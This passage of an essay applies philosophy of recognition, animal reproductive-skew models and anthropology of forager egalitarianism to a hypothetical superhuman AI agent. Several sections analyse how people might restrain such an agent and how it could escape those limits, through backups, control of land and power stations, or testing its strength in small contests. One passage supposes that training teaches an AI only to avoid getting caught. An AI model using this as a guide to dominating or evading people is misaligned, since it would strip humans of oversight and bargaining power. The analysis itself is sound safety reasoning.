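The American founders borrowed from the last two. They built a commercial republic and also divided power, so that one politician's ambition would check another's. Fukuyama says that an American politician can dream of being Caesar, but the system will let him be no more than a Jimmy Carter or a Ronald Reagan.

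Fukuyama doesn't want to get rid of megalothymia, because he expects that a society without it would have little art, poor government and a sluggish economy, and couldn't defend itself against more ambitious neighbours. He considers too much isothymia dangerous too, but less so, because attempts to abolish every difference between people eventually run into natural limits. He therefore thinks liberal societies have to contain megalothymia while giving it outlets, such as business and sport.

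Outlets for ambition, such as business, have worked less well than Fukuyama hoped. In 1992 he mentioned Donald Trump as a hugely ambitious man whose energies had gone safely into business. In *Identity and the End of History* (The American Interest, 2018), he admitted that business hadn't been enough for Trump. An outlet protects other people only while the ambitious person is content with it, and someone who gets rich in business can use the money to enter politics.

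Most of these methods would fail with an agent that could win every contest. No rival's ambition could counteract its own, and nobody could placate it with comforts it could take for itself. Plato's method is different because education is meant to change what the guardian wants, and it can happen before the guardian is strong enough to be dangerous. The education would have to work by then, since nobody could retrain the agent against its will afterwards.

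### Honneth on mutual recognition

The German philosopher Axel Honneth is more hopeful. In *The Struggle for Recognition* (1992), he builds on Hegel's writings from before the *Phenomenology* and describes three kinds of recognition that people need from one another. Love from family and friends gives them basic self-confidence, equal legal rights give them self-respect, and esteem for their particular abilities and achievements gives them self-esteem. People who suffer abuse, exclusion or contempt feel wronged, and when enough of them realise that they share the experience, they may organise and demand better treatment. Honneth thinks much moral progress comes about this way.

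If he is right, the desire for recognition need not be a desire to outrank others. One person can gain the right to vote without anybody else losing it. Esteem is harder to share because it usually involves comparison, but a society that values many kinds of contribution can admire both a nurse and a violinist without deciding which is better.

Honneth explains how people with too little respect can get more of it. His account is less useful for understanding someone who already has equal respect and wants to stand above everyone else. The progress he describes also depends on pressure from the people at the bottom, which an unbeatable agent could ignore unless it already cared what they thought.

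### Whether the motive is universal

All these writers may have mistaken the habits of their own societies for human nature. Hobbes's man who will fight over a smile sounds like a gentleman with a code of honour, and Kojève's master sounds like a warrior aristocrat. Rousseau made a similar complaint about Hobbes. *Pity and Human Weakness* (Warner, 2016) quotes him as saying that people felt pity for one another before "the birth of vanity". In *Emile ou de l'éducation*, he holds that love of oneself is always good, but that most of the forms it later takes would never appear without outside causes.

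Kojève, by contrast, thought that what makes people human is the wish to impose themselves on others and win their recognition, according to First Things' *Masters and Slaves*. This is closer to a definition than an empirical finding, because if someone pointed to a person with no wish to impose on anyone, Kojève could reply that this person wasn't fully human.

Fukuyama now appeals to evidence from animals and experiments. In *The Eras of Francis Fukuyama* (2026), Mounk asks him about apes that are happy to earn a grape until they become furious at seeing another ape earn a banana for the same behaviour. Fukuyama agrees that other primates care about equal recognition. They also discuss a game in which one player divides $100 and the other can accept or refuse. Many people refuse $10 if the other player would keep $90, although refusing leaves them with nothing.

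This counts against the view that culture alone creates the desire for recognition, but it supports isothymia much more than megalothymia. Someone who won't accept worse treatment than a neighbour doesn't necessarily want better treatment. The evidence from apes also counts against Kojève's view that only human beings struggle for recognition.

Honneth later argued that people everywhere depend on recognition but that their institutions shape how they seek it. This middle position is easier to defend than either extreme, and it allows for people to seek recognition through conquest in one society and through rival schools of flower arranging in another. Fukuyama, following Kojève, treats the flower arranging as an expression of megalothymia.

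If Rousseau was right that comparison comes from living with others, leaving a status drive out of an agent's reward function might not prevent it from developing one. An agent that began with only *amour de soi* could still learn to compare itself with others if people constantly ranked it and treated it according to its rank.

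## Mathematical models of how power differences become unequal shares

Hegel's lord keeps his bondsman alive because only a living person can acknowledge him. Animals tolerate weaker companions for more practical reasons. For example, a wasp that could drive a weaker wasp off the nest may let her stay because two wasps raise more young than one. For more than forty years, biologists have used mathematical models to try to work out how much of the breeding the weaker animal gets. These models deal with offspring rather than status, but they are the most exact account available of how a difference in power leads to unequal shares.

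Reproductive skew is how unequally the members of an animal group share breeding. Skew is complete if one female lays all the eggs. Sandra Vehrencamp's *A model for the evolution of despotic versus egalitarian societies* (1983) assumed that dominant animals take as much as they can, up to a limit set by their subordinates' outside options, meaning what subordinates could get by leaving the group or refusing to cooperate. Dominants have to share where leaving is easy, and can be despots where it is dangerous or pointless. In a 2013 retrospective, Reeve and Shen describe this limit as the paper's central idea.

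### The least a subordinate will accept

Take two unrelated animals, and suppose that the dominant one fully controls who breeds. Alone, it would raise 1 unit of offspring, which serves as the yardstick for everything else. The subordinate alone would raise x, and the two together would raise k. If the subordinate gets a share p of the joint total, it has pk offspring by staying and x by leaving. It therefore stays only if

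pk ≥ x, or p ≥ x/k.

A dominant in full control concedes exactly x/k, since there is no need to give more, which is why biologists call this the concession model. The dominant keeps k − x. It could have had 1 by itself, so it gains from the subordinate's company only if

k − x > 1, or k > 1 + x.

The two must raise more young together than they would in total apart. More generally, *Reproductive skew in cooperative breeding* states that n animals can all gain from living together, even with unequal shares, whenever the group raises more than n times as many young as an average loner.

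| Subordinate alone (x) | Pair together (k) | Least share (x/k) | Left for the dominant (k − x) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 31% | 1.10 | The subordinate stays and gets nearly a third |
| 0.01 | 1.05 | Just under 1% | 1.04 | The subordinate stays and gets almost nothing |
| 0.01 | 1.001 | 1% | 0.991 | The dominant does better by expelling it |

In the second row, the subordinate adds 5 per cent to what the dominant could do alone and gets less than 1 per cent of the total. In the third row, the subordinate still adds something, but keeping it uses up ten times that amount.

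The subordinate's total is x in both cases where it stays. If the pair in the first row became ten times as productive, the subordinate's share would drop to about 3 per cent and it would still have 0.5 offspring. Being useful keeps it from being expelled but doesn't give it more offspring. Reeve, Emlen and Keller (1998), in *Reproductive sharing in animal societies*, mention an exception that Reeve calls the bidding game, in which two or more dominants compete for the same helper. A more useful helper then gets a larger share, because it can go to whichever dominant offers more.

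### What relatedness and fighting change

Relatives share genes, so natural selection can favour an animal that gives up some of its own offspring to help a relative have more. The models handle this by counting each of the relative's offspring as worth a fraction r of one's own, where r is one half for full siblings in most animals. For the subordinate, staying is then worth pk + r(1 − p)k, and leaving is worth x + r. The least share it will accept is the p that makes these equal:

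p = [x − r(k − 1)] / [k(1 − r)].

Reeve and his co-authors give this formula, which reduces to x/k when r = 0. In the first row of the table, a sister would stay for a 25 per cent share, while a stranger would need 31 per cent. If the pair could raise 2.2 together, the stranger would need 23 per cent and the sister would stay without any share.

Relatives get worse terms than strangers. A dominant's sister benefits from the dominant's offspring, so she settles for less. The dominant benefits from her offspring too, but only half as much as from its own, so it still concedes as little as it can. Relatedness makes no difference to whether the two should live together. Nonacs and Hager (2011), in *The past, present and future of reproductive skew theory and experiments*, show that the condition for living together, k > 1 + x, is the same for sisters and strangers.

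So far, the subordinate's only threat has been to leave, but it may also be able to fight for control of everything. A dominant that wants to avoid a fight has to offer what biologists call a peace incentive. Suppose an unrelated subordinate has a probability f of winning and would then do as well as a lone dominant. It can expect f from fighting, so the dominant must give it a share of at least f/k to prevent a fight. In the second row of the table, a one-in-ten chance of winning would raise the subordinate's share from under 1 per cent to nearly 10 per cent. A subordinate that is certain to lose gets no peace incentive.

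Nonacs and Hager add that when animals fight over a nest or territory, a subordinate's outside option depends on its chance of winning. If holding the territory is worth S, and losing the fight and leaving is worth L, a subordinate that wins with probability c can expect cS + (1 − c)L. When c is zero, it can expect only L.

### When the dominant lacks full control

In biology's restraint model, the subordinate controls its own breeding and the dominant can only evict it. The subordinate breeds as much as it can without making eviction worthwhile. An unrelated dominant would evict it once the dominant's own part fell below the 1 it could produce alone, so the subordinate can take at most (k − 1)/k, which is 37.5 per cent in the first row of the table and nearly 5 per cent in the second. The concession and restraint models give the two ends of a range, and any share between them leaves both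 animals better off than they would be alone. The third row has no such range, because the dominant would tolerate at most 0.1 per cent and the subordinate needs 1 per cent. Under restraint, a more useful subordinate does get more, because it keeps everything the pair produces beyond what the dominant could produce alone.

In the tug-of-war model, from the same paper by Reeve and his colleagues, neither animal alone decides how the young are divided. Each uses some of the group's resources to compete for a bigger share, which leaves less for raising young. The subordinate is b times as efficient at competing as the dominant, where b is 1 if they are evenly matched. If the animals are unrelated, the dominant gets a share of 1/(1 + √b). If the subordinate is a quarter as efficient, it gets a third of the young and the dominant gets two thirds.

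Unrelated animals use up exactly half of the group's potential output competing over it, so a pair that could have produced 1.6 without a contest produces 0.8. When b is a quarter, the dominant gets 0.53 and the subordinate 0.27, so both would have done better alone. Some theorists conclude that such groups would break up, while others think that both animals would compete less to keep the group together.

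The outside option doesn't appear in the tug-of-war formula, and relatedness has little effect on the result. As r goes from 0 to 1, the dominant's share rises by at most 0.15 for any value of b. Field studies should therefore be able to tell the models apart, because a concession model predicts that relatedness and the chances of breeding alone both affect the shares.

The tug-of-war model also predicts, strangely, that very weak subordinates put more effort into competing the worse they are at it. A nearly helpless one would spend almost half of the group's resources on a struggle it was bound to lose. Nonacs and Hager attribute this to the assumption that competitive strength rises in direct proportion to effort. When they tried S-shaped curves, in which a small effort achieves almost nothing, the subordinate sometimes gave up competing entirely, and in other cases the two animals kept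 escalating and backing down without settling. Giving up seems the more sensible prediction for anyone facing an opponent that always wins. But Nonacs and Hager also point out that a theorist could make the model fit any set of data by choosing suitable curves, so a good fit alone is poor evidence for it.

### How the models did in animals

In 1998, Reeve and his colleagues thought the data mostly supported the concessions model, though they wanted more data before ruling out the tug-of-war model. Nonacs and Hager's 2011 review was much less encouraging.

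Female moorhens sometimes lay in a shared nest, and genetic tests of the young suggest that subordinates do at least as well as they would alone, which is the theory's basic requirement. Skew is also higher when the females are close relatives, usually a mother and daughter. Acorn woodpeckers don't fit the theory, because some females stay even though they get such a small share of their group's breeding that they would apparently do better to leave.

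The woodpeckers are the more typical case. Only four of the studies that Nonacs and Hager reviewed had estimated what subordinates could get outside the group, and in three of them the subordinate's share was often below the minimum it should have accepted. They also counted 45 tests, within single populations, of whether relatedness or competitive advantage correlated with skew or aggression, and 34 found no significant relation. A test that covers too few nests can miss a real effect, but 34 is a lot of tests to explain that way. Aggression may also have been the wrong thing to measure. Nonacs (2006) had already argued, in *The rise and fall of transactional skew theory*, that the darts, lunges and bites of paper wasps have nothing to do with setting their shares.

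An animal may stay for less than it could get elsewhere because it is waiting to inherit the nest, in which case a count of this year's eggs understates what it gains. That seems a good explanation for some species, but by one estimate, a paper wasp's chance of inheriting was too small to make waiting worthwhile for distant relatives and strangers. Wasps may instead stay because they can't tell very well who their sisters are. If most of its companions are sisters, a wasp that joins the group will rarely lose much, so natural selection against joining will be weak.

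The theory does better at explaining why some populations and species share breeding more equally than others. Nonacs and Hager cite two populations of the pukeko, a swamphen, in which breeding was more unequal where the birds had poorer prospects of nesting alone (though the populations may have differed in other ways). In cichlid fish, breeding is more unequal where helpers are more closely related to the breeders, according to *Age‐ and sex‐dependent variation in relatedness corresponds to reproductive skew*. Helpers in *J. ornatus* are mostly unrelated to the breeders and are the parents of 41 to 56 per cent of the young. In *N. pulcher*, where groups mix relatives and non-relatives, helpers are the parents of 2.5 to 19 per cent. Helpers in the closely related groups of *N. obscurus* have underdeveloped gonads and may not breed at all.

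Later studies of single species have also had mixed results. Andrade, Miranda and colleagues (2016), in *Reproductive concessions between related and unrelated members promote eusociality in bees*, found that dominant females of one orchid bee control breeding but concede some of it to subordinates, including unrelated ones. The restraint model had less support in Cant, Hodge and colleagues' *Reproductive control via eviction (but not the threat of eviction)* (2010), a study of banded mongooses. As the model assumes, dominant females lose out when subordinates breed and respond by evicting them in groups, but the researchers found no evidence that the threat of eviction made subordinates limit their breeding.

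This record is a good reason not to treat the formulas as laws of social life. It counts less against using them for a superhuman agent, because Nonacs and Hager's main objection is that animals don't seem to track relatedness, strength and outside options and adjust their behaviour to match. Unlike a wasp, an artificial agent could calculate x/k. Whether it would act on the result depends on what it wants, and we can't learn that from studying wasps.

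### When cooperation makes a group more equal

Subordinates in the concession model can only accept their share or leave. In *Gains to cooperation drive the evolution of egalitarianism* (2021), Hooper, Kaplan and Jaeggi also let the weaker party stay and refuse to help.

These models combine two standard games. In the hawk-dove game, which has the same structure as Chicken, two individuals both want something valuable. Two doves share it, a hawk takes all of it from a dove, and two hawks fight. In the prisoner's dilemma, two individuals produce more if they both cooperate, but each is tempted to let the other do the work. A "leveller" links the games by refusing to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma with anyone who has played hawk in the hawk-dove game.

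Suppose the prize is worth 10. A hawk that meets a dove gets all 10 instead of the 5 it would get by sharing, so it gains 5 by bullying. If a leveller then withholds cooperation worth 8 to the hawk, the hawk ends up 3 worse off than if it had shared, but if that cooperation is worth only 3, the hawk is still 2 better off.

Hooper says in Nautilus' *The Math That Says Egalitarianism Is Possible* that he likes to start the model with a population of hawks, none of whom cooperate. A few levellers then appear by mutation. When cooperation is valuable enough, hawks do best if they back down when a leveller punishes them. Once these "acquiescent hawks" are common, levellers do better than hawks and take over, and the population settles into a state with hardly any bullying. When cooperation isn't valuable enough, levellers can't spread.

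Hooper and his colleagues also found that human foraging groups that relied more on cooperation were more equal. That fits the model, although equality might itself make people more willing to cooperate. Hooper told Nautilus that very large gains from cooperation are rare in nature and that humans are unusual in having them so often. Concentrated resources that are easy to defend make hierarchy more likely.

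The mechanism depends on people being able to withhold their help. Zeng and colleagues make the same point about primates more generally, since subordinates have leverage over a dominant only if it can't get what they provide by force. A chimpanzee can take food by force, but it can't easily force another to groom it properly or back it up in a fight.

### What people would have to bargain with

Applying the models to people living under a superhuman agent means asking what they could get without it and what it would lose without them. Both could be close to nothing. If people could still farm and manufacture for themselves, the agent would have to leave them at least that well off to get their willing help. If they couldn't but were still slightly useful, they would be in the position of the subordinate in the table's second row. Once machines did everything more cheaply, people would be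 in the third row, where the dominant does better without the subordinate. They might also have nowhere to go, unlike an expelled bird, which can try the next marsh.

In the concession model, an agent could grow very rich without making people richer. The subordinate gets x however large k becomes, so a thousandfold rise in output could all go to the agent. In the animal models, the habitat largely fixes x, but an agent that controlled the land and the power stations could lower x by making people's alternatives worse, and it would keep everything they lost. Since the agent would win any fight, it would also have no reason to offer people a peace incentive.

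Competition between agents could improve people's terms. If several agents needed human help and people could move from one to another, something like the bidding game would apply, and people would gain from being useful. The leveller's strategy might also work, as long as people had something that no agent could take by force or make for itself. Hooper doubts that it can work on rich people who live in fortresses, cut off from everyone else. It would be even less likely to work on an agent that didn't depend on people for anything.

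The models apply poorly to the desire for status, because breeding and status are different things. In Verreaux's sifaka, a lemur included in Nonacs and Hager's review, one male usually fathers nearly all the young with little sign of aggression or competition. The other males may be waiting their turn. An animal's share of the offspring is therefore a poor guide to how much others fear or defer to it. Two animals can also have more offspring by working together, but only one of them can rank first.

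A status drive would also change what the dominant could get alone. The dominant in the table could raise 1 unit of offspring alone, but an agent that wanted people's admiration or fear would get none without them. Replacing the 1 with 0 changes the condition for keeping the subordinate from k > 1 + x to k > x, which holds even in the third row. The agent still wouldn't have to give people more than the minimum.

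The agent might give people more if it cared about them, but the models are a poor guide here too, because they represent concern for others as a constant fraction, r. In these models, an agent that valued each unit of people's welfare half as much as a unit of its own would still concede as little as possible, because it would lose one unit and gain only the equivalent of half a unit each time. People who came to care about the agent would make themselves worse off, as the sister does when she stays for 25 per cent.

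Real concern for others rarely works this mechanically. Most people would give a starving neighbour a loaf of bread without valuing the neighbour's welfare above their own, because the neighbour needs the loaf far more than they do. An agent with vast resources that cared about people in this way could easily give them far more than x.

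## How human groups restrain dominant individuals, and what happens when they cannot

A subordinate wasp can leave, fight or stop helping. People can also discuss whoever is pushing them around and decide together how to respond. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues that small human groups used this ability for thousands of generations to stop anyone from ruling them.

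### How the weak hold down the strong

Boehm thinks people naturally tend to dominate others and to resent anyone who dominates them. Most people can't be on top, so they settle for making sure nobody is. He calls the result a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which the rank and file form a coalition to restrain anyone who starts acting like a boss. This arrangement mainly covers relations between heads of households, who are usually men, and many of these men dominate their wives and children at home.

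The mildest sanctions come before anyone has done anything wrong. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, a hunter who has killed a large animal is expected to come home and say he saw nothing much. The people who help him carry the meat then complain loudly about walking so far for a pile of bones. A !Kung healer explained to the anthropologist Richard Lee that a young man who kills a lot of meat starts to think of himself as a chief, and that someday his pride will make him kill somebody. "In this way we cool his heart and make him gentle," he said. The owner of the first arrow to hit the animal gets the credit and shares out the meat. Men often trade arrows, so the owner may not have been at the hunt.

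Boehm describes what groups do about people who don't mind mockery. When a chief lost the respect of the Arapaho of North America, they let him keep his title but ignored his orders. The Batek of Malaysia moved away from men who were too belligerent. The Utku, an Inuit band in northern Canada, ostracised the anthropologist Jean Briggs for three months because they found her too assertive, although one of their families had adopted her. Other groups depose a leader or expel him.

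Groups tend to kill a bully when they are too frightened of him to try anything milder, since the first person to criticise him may be the next to die. They often ask one of his own relatives to kill him, so that nobody has to avenge him. In a case Boehm takes from the Arctic writer Peter Freuchen, a man in a settlement of Inuit outcasts took another man's wife and taunted the husband about it. He then took a second man's wife and forbade her husband to speak to her. Eventually, one of the two husbands and another man killed him. This was closer to revenge than to a sentence passed by the community, but in other reports the whole band agreed on the killing.

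### What the survey can and can't establish

Boehm searched perhaps half of the ethnography available in English and French for reports of people restraining someone who wanted power. He found only a few dozen usable reports in scores of books about foragers. They included executions on three continents and groups deserting a leader on two. He did not take a random sample, and he thinks many of the reports of executions came from stories that people told anthropologists, who rarely saw an execution themselves.

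Boehm knew of no nomadic band in which a bully had ruled for life or passed his power to a successor. The closest case was a physically powerful shaman in Greenland who had killed repeatedly and whose frightened neighbours treated him with great respect. Nobody had punished him by the time the observers left. Boehm supposed that somebody dealt with him later, but had no evidence of it. Boehm's survey may also count only the successes, because a band that had permanently given in to a strong man would look to later visitors like a small chiefdom. The survey is therefore good evidence that people can hold down a bully, but we can't reliably estimate from it how often they fail.

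Other anthropologists have explained equality among foragers as an unintended result of their circumstances. Nomads can't carry much property, for instance, so nobody gets rich. In a 1993 paper, partly reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, Boehm replies that egalitarian groups live in too many different circumstances for any such explanation to cover them all. Some farm, and some live in permanent villages.

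Circumstances still seem to matter a good deal. The Kwakiutl of North America's Pacific coast lived by foraging, but they settled in villages, stored food and became hierarchical. Their neighbours the Tolowa also settled and stored food, yet kept their leaders weak. In the 1993 paper, Boehm notes that a community can easily kill a tyrant who has no bodyguards or loyal police force. A man with a full storehouse can feed bodyguards, which may partly explain why stored food makes hierarchy more likely.

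### Execution and self-domestication

The primatologist Richard Wrangham thinks that killing bullies changed human nature. Wrangham (2021), in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, starts from the fact that planned killing carries little risk for the killers, because people who can talk can agree on a time and place and leave their victim no chance to gather allies. Groups could therefore kill men who flew into violent rages. Such men would have left fewer descendants, and over at least 12,000 generations people would have become tamer, much as farm animals did. Wrangham calls this self-domestication and dates its first signs to about 300,000 years ago.

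An alliance that can safely kill the most frightening man in the group can kill anyone else too. Such alliances could kill people for being thieves or troublemakers, or for supposedly bringing bad luck. Wrangham, following Boehm, thinks this threat made it safer to share, conform and care about one's reputation, and that natural selection eventually favoured people who wanted to do these things anyway.

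Boehm and Wrangham disagree about what made killing so effective in humans. Boehm suggested that moral outrage helped, but Wrangham points out that outrage can't have started the process if the process produced human morality. He doubts that weapons started it either, because people already had sophisticated spears 400,000 years ago, while the earliest known arrows are only 60,000 to 70,000 years old. He credits language instead. Chimpanzees sometimes gang up and kill a member of their own group, but he thinks that without language they can't plan the killing of a despot.

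Wrangham admits that nobody knows how often early humans executed anyone, and that theorists haven't worked out when subordinates gain by killing a strong leader who might also be useful to them. The hypothesis is plausible but hard to test. If it is true, much of people's mildness comes from a long history that an artificial agent wouldn't share, and programmers would have to supply the mildness some other way. They would also need to be careful about which human traits they copied, because under the hypothesis people became less likely to lash out when provoked but were also very good at planned killing.

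### How equal foragers really are

Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, find that supposedly egalitarian societies are often unequal in seven respects, including leadership, land, relations between men and women, and number of children. They suggest calling a society egalitarian if most people can secure their own food, status and independence. People may do this by demanding a share of what others have, humbling anyone who acts superior, or moving camp, none of which requires valuing equality.

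A recent experiment with the Hadza, Tanzanian foragers known for sharing, supports this view. In *Egalitarianism among hunter-gatherers* (2026), Stibbard-Hawkes, Smith and colleagues gave 117 adults either more or less food than an unnamed campmate. Each person was promised anonymity and could then privately give food to the campmate or take some away. About 41 per cent gave and 30 per cent took more. Shares were nearly equal only when other people could also take food. Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers* adds that many people took everything.

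These results fit Boehm's theory quite well, since he never thought foragers lacked the desire to get ahead. They fit less well with the idea that generations of sanctions have made people want equality for its own sake, although a large minority gave food away when nobody could have punished them for keeping it.

The claim that most human societies were egalitarian before farming is also in doubt. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* mentions archaeological signs of inequality, including slavery, among foragers on the Pacific Northwest coast. Today's foragers may not be typical of earlier foragers, who had the best land to themselves.

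### When nobody can restrain the ruler

The anthropologist Laura Betzig has collected much of the evidence about rulers hardly anyone could resist. In *Despotism and Differential Reproduction* (1986), she compared about a hundred societies and found that where powerful men could kill their subjects with impunity, they also tended to have the most wives and concubines. Her later work describes emperors who kept hundreds of women or more. Some geneticists have traced a male lineage common in Asia to Genghis Khan.

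In nonindustrial societies, men's status is only weakly correlated with their reproductive success. Von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016), in *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, combined 288 results from 46 studies. They counted strength, hunting skill, wealth and political influence as kinds of status, and compared them with outcomes such as the number of wives and surviving children. The average correlation was 0.19, so status explained less than 4 per cent of the variation. An analysis of other male primates found a correlation of 0.80, but it compared rank only with mating, which a dominant male can control more easily than the survival of his young.

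Status did not matter less among foragers, although von Rueden and Jaeggi had expected that it might if foragers are more egalitarian. The figure was 0.18 for foragers, 0.17 for people who tend gardens, 0.18 for plough farmers and 0.29 for herders, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

*Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* (Ross, Hooper and colleagues, 2023) made a larger comparison, using records of 80,223 people from 90 societies and data on 49 other mammal species. Its measure of inequality is zero when differences in number of offspring are no greater than chance would produce. On average, men were less unequal than males of other mammals, while women were about as unequal as other females. The contrast was greatest where males commonly have several mates. There, on a rescaled version of the measure, men scored 0.59 lower than other male mammals,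 and the gap between the sexes was 0.80 smaller in humans. Humans were still well within the range for mammals.

Men often marry far fewer wives than their wealth would seem to allow, and Ross and colleagues also give a reason that doesn't depend on other people restraining them. A father's land, cattle and time have to be divided among his children, so each additional wife brings him less. *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition* describes how few men in the Arctic can support a second wife, because families there live almost entirely on what men catch. Societies that require monogamy didn't have clearly lower inequality among men than societies that allow several wives. An artificial agent that wanted to be admired or feared wouldn't have to divide limited resources like these each time it gained a subject.

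A study of a few hundred villagers will almost never include an emperor, so the averages don't contradict the stories about emperors. Von Rueden and Jaeggi themselves suggest that men at the very top may escape the trade-offs that hold back everyone else. A superhuman agent would be much more like an emperor than a villager.

### The rulers we hear about

Even so, the despots are a biased sample. Many of them fought their way to the throne or killed their brothers to keep it, so they probably wanted power more than most people do. Their behaviour shows what ruthless people do with absolute power, not how it would affect a person picked at random. Chroniclers also had reasons to exaggerate, either to flatter a king's virility or to discredit the dynasty their employer had just overthrown, and they had less to write about when a king was moderate and left his subjects alone.

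Some rulers did not take everything their power allowed. The Hongzhi Emperor, who ruled Ming China from 1487 to 1505, is said to have had one wife and no concubines, although custom allowed him as many as he liked. The Indian emperor Ashoka conquered Kalinga in the third century BC, then had inscriptions carved expressing his remorse and renouncing further conquest. His case is weaker evidence of restraint, because he was describing himself, kept Kalinga, and warned the forest peoples that he could still punish them. Diocletian gave up the Roman Empire in 305 and retired to his palace on the Adriatic, but he had been seriously ill.

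These cases count against the view that a ruler who can take everything always will. We can't tell from them how often such rulers hold back, because nobody has counted the moderate rulers and the despots in the same way. Even absolute emperors had to worry about poison, revolts and their own guards, so caution may explain some of this moderation. The Hongzhi Emperor's monogamy is hard to explain that way, because taking a concubine would not have put him in more danger.

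Strong status-seeking doesn't always lead to hoarding either. *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions* describes New Guinea communities in which "Great-men" competed for standing through war, hunting and ritual without becoming richer than their neighbours. In other communities, "Big-men" accumulated pigs and shells but became prominent by giving them away. Ambitious men did what their culture admired, but their neighbours could also have refused to follow them.

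### Limits that lie outside the agent

Some limits on a dominant person are external, such as neighbours who can hit back, and others come from what the person wants. An agent that wins every contest would escape most of the external limits, though not always for the same reason.

Boehm's foragers can keep each other in line because no man is as strong as three others together. The Greenland shaman may have survived because each of his neighbours was too frightened to act first. A superhuman agent would defeat even humans who overcame that fear and acted together, so only other AIs could still form a coalition strong enough to restrain it.

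Weapons reduce the advantage of physical strength. A Hadza man who would lose a fair fight against a much stronger man can still kill him with a bow, by ambushing him or shooting him in his sleep. An artificial agent would therefore be unbeatable only if it were also safe from sabotage, hacking, and surprise attacks while shut down for repairs. An AI that could defeat any army would still have reason to treat people well if they could cut its power.

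Followers who dislike a leader can often leave to join relatives in another band, which weakens the leader. This works less well in the Arctic, where a family that leaves without a band to join may die. If an agent controlled every habitable place, people would have nowhere to go, though they could still withhold admiration if the agent wanted it.

A ruler's dependence on other people's labour restrains him. A king needs farmers, soldiers and tax collectors, and he can't watch all of them. If he treats them too badly, they work slowly, hide their grain or open the gates to his enemies. Even his bodyguards might turn against him. An AI would depend on people in much the same way, however well it fought, until machines under its control could build its chips and run its power stations.

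A man who wins a fight may break an arm and be easier for the next challenger to beat, so even very strong people have a reason to avoid unnecessary fights. An artificial agent could fight through cheap machines and keep backups of itself, so it would have much less to lose. It might still leave people alone in a trivial dispute if crushing them would damage a factory it cared about more.

**Ageing and death.** Even a human tyrant whom nobody can defeat eventually grows old and dies. His subjects may hate his son just as much, but the succession gives them a chance to bargain or rebel. Software can move to new hardware indefinitely, so an artificial ruler would escape this limit however good it was at contests, and people couldn't just outwait it.

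Uncertainty about winning can restrain a bully in a foraging band. He can't be sure who is gossiping about him or whether his cousin has already agreed to kill him, so he has reason to be careful even if nobody is plotting. An unbeatable agent that didn't yet know it was unbeatable would have similar reason to be careful, but it could find out by starting with small contests, or by studying people until it could predict what they would do. This would be a poor limit for people to rely on, since it would weaken each time the agent succeeded. Doubt can also make an agent more aggressive. Hobbes argued that people who fear their neighbours may attack them first.

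### Limits inside its motives

An agent with no reason to fear people might still not want to dominate them. It might care what happens to them or dislike breaking promises. It might also want only a little status, though it is uncertain whether status satisfies anyone for long. These motives don't depend on the possibility of losing, so they would remain even if the agent won every contest.

Fear of punishment can look like sincere restraint from the outside. A man who never boasts because his neighbours would laugh at him behaves like one who finds boasting distasteful, but only the second would stay modest after becoming king. The same applies to fear of exposure, at least when people fear it only because of what others could do in response.

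People's self-restraint may have come partly from group punishment. Boehm suggests in *The moral consequences of social selection* that conscience evolved because people who controlled themselves avoided the punishments their groups inflicted on bullies, thieves and cheats. A conscience that evolved this way can still work when nobody is watching, just as people enjoy sweet food without thinking about calories.

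Programmers might likewise hope that training an agent while people can still correct it will make it care about behaving well. But the agent might only learn not to get caught, as in Byrnes's example of an AI that programmers punish for lying. The Hadza who gave food away in private grew up under much the same sanctions as those who took more, and any of them might have shared in camp, where others could see what they had and ask for some.

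## Experiments on what winning and holding power do

An agent's concern for people, or its having only a weak desire for status, protects people only as long as winning doesn't change these motives. Researchers can test for such changes in experiments by deciding who wins or gets power, then comparing people or fish that were alike to begin with. We can't learn this from histories of kings, because kings may have differed from other people before they gained power.

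### Winning makes the next win likelier

In many species, an animal that has just won a fight is more likely to win the next one, which biologists call the winner effect. Strong animals keep winning anyway, so to isolate the effect, researchers have to rig the first fight. In *Does losing reduce the tendency to engage with rivals to reach mates?*, researchers made male mosquitofish winners or losers by housing them for a day with a smaller or larger male. Each fish then had to swim past a cylinder in a narrow corridor to reach females. Winners were more likely than losers to reach them when the cylinder held a larger male, but not when it was empty or held a juvenile. The difference lasted at least a week. So winning had changed how the fish behaved near a dangerous rival, rather than making them bolder in general or keener on females.

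Hormones can produce the winner effect. According to *Androgen modulation of social decision-making mechanisms in the brain*, cichlid fish that have won once win their next fight about 90 per cent of the time, and blocking the action of androgens (male hormones such as testosterone) reduces this to chance. But *Sexual phenotype drives variation in endocrine responses to social challenge* describes a hermaphroditic fish, the mangrove killifish, in which winning affects later fights without changing androgen levels. A machine has no testosterone, but it could show a winner effect if something else in it played the same role.

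Researchers have traced part of the mechanism in mice using the tube test, in which two mice enter a narrow tube from opposite ends and one has to back out. *The Neural Circuit Architecture of Social Hierarchy in Rodents and Primates* reviews work by Zhou and colleagues (2017), who found cells in the prefrontal cortex that fire faster while a mouse pushes or holds its ground, but not while it retreats. Winning strengthens the connections to this area from the thalamus, a relay station deeper in the brain. *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence* explains that stimulating those connections with light is enough to make a mouse win and rise in rank. Winning therefore makes further wins more likely. In *Molecular and neural control of social hierarchy by forebrain-thalamocortical circuit*, Nelson, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) found a similar circuit strengthened in high-ranking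 males and weakened in low-ranking ones.

A mouse that pushes harder may have a stronger desire to win, be more confident of winning, or be slower to give up, and the experiments don't separate these explanations. In an agent that already wins everything, only a stronger desire to win would make its motives worse.

### Testosterone in people

Male rhesus monkeys have more testosterone after winning a fight and less after losing one, and researchers have looked for the same pattern in people since 1980. *Effects of competition outcome on testosterone concentrations in humans* (Geniole, Bird and colleagues, 2016) combined 60 comparisons covering more than 2,500 people. Testosterone rose by about 8 per cent in winners and hardly changed in losers. Winners and losers differed by 0.20 standard deviations, which is small.

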